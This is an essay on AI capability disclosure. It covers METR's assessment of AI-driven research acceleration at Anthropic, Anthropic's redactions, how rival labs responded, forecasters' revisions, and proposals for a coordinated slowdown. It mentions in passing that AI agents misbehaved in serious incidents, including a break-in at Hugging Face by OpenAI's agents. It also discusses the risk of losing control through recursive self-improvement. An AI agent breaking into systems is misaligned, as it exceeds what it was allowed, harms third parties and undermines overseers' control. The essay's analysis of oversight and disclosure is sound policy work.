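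Keeping quiet until everything was ready also caused problems. Ten days after Anthropic privately shared its November papers, *Nature* was reporting rumours of a devastating breakthrough, and speculation soon turned to RSA, which the papers did not concern. Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought people should have waited for the disclosure.

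An unusual silence can also reveal a secret, as it did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. Valsorda (2026) quotes Aaronson's public remark that a vague parallel with fission research in 1939 and 1940 was the clearest warning he could offer about the urgency of moving to post-quantum cryptography. Aaronson was worried about quantum computers, but the same reasoning applies to a company that stops discussing its cryptography results.

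Defensive measures can also give attackers clues. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one widely used method. They may have had reasons other than a known weakness, but an attacker would naturally look there first. A group of more than 20 cryptographers that had reviewed Anthropic's November papers wants AI companies to go further and share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. This would be very useful to engineers choosing a replacement, but also to an attacker, who could concentrate on any systems in use that were not listed as having resisted.

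## Disclosures about AI speeding up AI research

A model that speeds up AI research helps its developer reach every later capability threshold sooner, including those for hacking and biology. A rival that hears of such a model may put more of its own computing power into automating research. If that works, the rival will also reach later capabilities sooner, whether or not it hears any news about them.

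Suppose a rival is six months behind the leader and both progress at the same pace until the leader doubles its pace. The table shows the follow time for two later capabilities.

| How long the leader would have needed at the old pace | Follow time if the rival keeps the old pace | Follow time if the rival also doubles at once |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 months | 3 months |
| Two years | 18 months | 3 months |

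Each month the rival waits before doubling its pace adds half a month to both follow times in the last column, so news that persuades it to double four months earlier would shorten both by two months. Besides deciding to double its pace, a company needs models good enough to help with research, and it has to take chips away from customers or training runs.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if a developer reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research.

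### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

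METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

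METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Analysing the data in other ways produced speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

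The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise an unchanged pace. A rival without access to Anthropic's internal results could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

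METR was less sure about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, and the AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

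METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training the models, had not caused the acceleration. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before a training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this research computing as AI produced more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

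(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Under this formula, AI would have to multiply Anthropic's effective labour about 3.5 times to double progress by itself. If research computing doubled as well, labour would only have to double. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by 46 per cent, so AI would account for less than half of the acceleration in that case. AI's share depends partly on definition, though. If Anthropic expanded its research computing because AI had made the extra experiments worthwhile, one could fairly credit AI with the computing's contribution too.

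METR also listed reasons its estimate might be wrong. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But further automation could speed progress up again. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work.

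### How Anthropic came to announce a crossing

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of progress, whether observed or expected. An estimate of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, is just below that threshold.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording in July.

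In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its AI research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

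METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced the crossing on 10 November, 118 days after that date, in an amended filing for its initial public offering. The company said it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The same filing set the price at $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

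A forecast is weak proof that something can be done, even from the people with the best information. Rivals could learn more about what had already happened from METR's estimate five days earlier than from the filing. But the filing did show that Anthropic's leaders, who had seen everything METR had seen and more, expected the fast pace to count as crossing the threshold.

A securities filing is more credible than a blog post in one respect, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to tell investors that AI was accelerating its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October filing as saying that the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Crossing the threshold could therefore reassure investors and alarm regulators, so it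 is hard to say whether the company had more reason to exaggerate or understate the acceleration.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

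Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

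| Question | What the public version gives | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is progress? | About twice the earlier rate | More detailed estimates |
| What is causing it? | Mostly AI assistance, and not faster growth in training compute | Exactly what drives the speed-up |
| Can it continue? | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | The analysis of the bottlenecks |
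| What did METR see? | A summary of the kinds of data | A detailed description of the data |

The published column already contains some information about methods. A company that had been waiting for fully autonomous AI researchers before investing heavily could learn that assistants had apparently been enough, that it did not need to expand its training runs faster than before, and that the investment would probably keep paying off for another year. The Smyth Report had helped Soviet engineers in a similar way.

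A rival would still not know which research tasks AI had sped up most, or how much computing power the agents needed. Tadepalli's disagreement with METR shows why these details could matter. A company that attributes most of the speed-up to AI labour would run more agents, while one that credits research computing would reserve more chips for experiments. With the redacted data, a rival might be able to work out how to divide its budget between the two.

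McCandlish's argument is therefore plausible, but it applies more strongly to some readers than to others. OpenAI and Google have strong models, can measure how much those models help their researchers, and can hire people who have worked at Anthropic. A company with a good model but little idea how to use it in research would gain more from the redacted pages. Nobody outside Anthropic can judge how much more, or tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business.

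### The cost to outside checking

METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's team disagreed about some of it. Other researchers cannot interpret this evidence themselves because they cannot see it.

Readers of the public version of the August risk report were told that the acceleration was below the threshold, while readers of the private version were told that it was very close and might be above. METR corrected the public impression about three months later, which it could do only because Anthropic had let it see the private version.

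Anthropic was not obliged to give METR that much access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though Anthropic supplied the AI usage for this one. METR was willing to say that the August report understated the acceleration, which is some evidence of its independence.

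Even an evaluator with complete freedom could not settle the matter by inspection alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in September that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore considers it premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If experts disagree about what the evidence means, a confidential review tells the public only what one group of experts thinks.

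Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers would regularly disclose four kinds of information about models they use internally: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. Public disclosures would include what share of the company's internal AI use goes to these models, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would update their test scores after each major new internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

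Developers would publish only summaries, to avoid helping competitors. They would share the rest in confidence with regulators and trusted outsiders, and could delay publishing the most sensitive facts. METR's work at Anthropic followed much the same pattern and shows the weakness of this compromise, because the summary included the conclusions but left out most of what had persuaded the evaluators.

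Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go much further. In an interview summarised in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, he proposed legally requiring all AI researchers to post information on their training runs in a public database that anyone could watch in real time, and he expected rival companies to do so. This would give rivals much of McCandlish's roadmap. But, as in Gan's model of full disclosure, no developer could keep a lead by hiding its methods if all of them had to publish.

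Others have asked only that the US Congress see METR's full report. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. Lawmakers could then check whether the redactions matched the stated reason, and competitors would not see the contents unless someone leaked them.

### What rivals said before and after

Anthropic's main rivals already thought AI might soon speed up AI research before METR published its report. On 28 July, 100 days before the report, employees of frontier developers wrote in an open letter that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI was also working towards an AI researcher that could make progress on its own by March 2028, according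 to The Indian Express.

Rivals could also have followed Anthropic's estimates as they rose. In September the company put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it gave 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 before METR reported. METR's 1.9 was a modest increase for anyone who had read those documents. METR added an outsider's confirmation and its view that AI was the main cause.

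Google DeepMind seemed the least convinced of the rivals. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment.

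But by the end of November, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International.

News from Anthropic could have changed his mind, but there are more ordinary explanations. The October report was a measurement, while in an interview he had more freedom to describe progress generously. The two statements may also be compatible. If progress would otherwise have slowed because the easy improvements were used up, AI could be contributing a lot while the index continued on its old trend. Google DeepMind also released several models that autumn, so its staff may have had new results of their own to draw on.

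OpenAI published its own figures on 22 November, 17 days after METR's report. Its post "Perplexity and Intelligence" showed the company's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. METR would have expected a slowdown, because under the usual scaling laws each further improvement takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

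This figure can't be compared with the doubling at Anthropic, because nobody knows how much useful ability a given fall in loss brings. OpenAI's acceleration began early in the year, months before METR started work at Anthropic, so METR's findings cannot have caused it. Two companies whose models had become good at programming seem to have begun speeding up at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. METR's report may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its record. OpenAI wrote in the same post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

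Evidence that rivals changed their plans is much harder to find than evidence that they changed their statements. Only a month passed between METR's report and early December, too little time to build a data centre or complete a large training run. The main thing a company could change in that time was how it divided its existing chips between customers, training and internal research. Developers don't routinely publish this division, though Charnock and colleagues want them to. OpenAI or Google could have moved a large share of its computing power to automated research in November without anyone outside noticing.

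Smaller developers had more to learn from METR's summary because they lacked comparable results of their own. But they also have weaker models and fewer chips, and the summary contained little about how to make up for these disadvantages.

### Forecasters who revised and forecasters who had already done so

The clearest changes of mind came from people who study AI companies from outside. Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", Mother Jones reports. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI builds better AI ever faster. His colleague Eli Lifland said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*.

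METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder and depends on growing computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those who worked on the project thought the pace had probably doubled.

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts because, he wrote, "I had already made major ones". People inside the companies had been saying for months that their private information was alarming, and he thought outsiders should have taken this into account. Benjamin Todd, another forecaster, had extrapolated from Anthropic's published figures on the share of its research that AI led and concluded that AI would lead most of it by mid-2027.

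Forecasts written before the news are better evidence of what people expected than claims made afterwards. Mowshowitz cites one by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The top of that range is also the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it. Greenblatt may therefore turn out to have been nearly right or wrong by a wide margin, and one would need the redacted evidence to tell which.

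A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much", and the magazine notes that the most alarmed people belong to a small community in which many know one another. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence, although she thought that some existing evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters and others who changed their minds most were least able to speed up AI, because they had no training runs to redirect. Companies that train models could already see how much AI was speeding up their own research.

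### Slowing down together

News that AI is speeding up research can also make developers more willing to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way for leading developers to pause together and verify that the others had stopped. The company warned that without one, a slowdown might let the "least cautious" developers catch up (WTOP's *Anthropic urges a way to pause AI development as risks grow* (2026)).

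The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and it said competition put every company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the signatories, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*.

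On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a commitment at the White House. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* criticises the commitment as voluntary and non-binding.

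All this happened before METR published its assessment, so the assessment cannot have caused it. The companies were worried because their AI agents had misbehaved in several serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and because progress already seemed to be accelerating. Cotra wrote in September that the combination had persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that developers should slow down soon. Belief in the speed-up had therefore contributed to support for restraint before anyone outside the companies had measured it.

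Afterwards, some people connected to rivals argued for immediate action. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures that month that developers should probably slow down now (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He was speaking for himself, not announcing a company decision.

The strongest evidence of a changed plan comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz had concluded from its October filing that the company would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

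Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that delaying the run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The estimate comes from a model, but such a small effect is plausible if most progress depends on research that continues during the delay. Researchers can also spend the time improving the methods for the delayed run.

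Another of Amodei's measures is aimed more directly at the research loop. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. With that delay, researchers at a company that finishes a new model every six weeks would use the previous model a third of the time. Amodei also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every model in that six-week cycle counted as much stronger, the company's researchers would always be at least one model behind.

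A rival that trusts such limits has less reason to race, but one that doubts them may conclude from METR's estimate that the leader is about to extend its lead. In the table at the start, a six-month lag grows to 18 months if the rival keeps its old pace. To address this doubt, Amodei proposes having outside evaluators work inside every leading company, an idea OpenAI's Sam Altman has supported. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. If its competitors do the same, each company could learn from the evaluators whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace, without seeing how those companies worked.

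Until then, news that a rival is speeding up can also weaken Anthropic's existing promise to delay, which depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon cross the same threshold. OpenAI published its loss record 12 days after Anthropic announced the crossing, and Anthropic could hardly claim to have such evidence after that.
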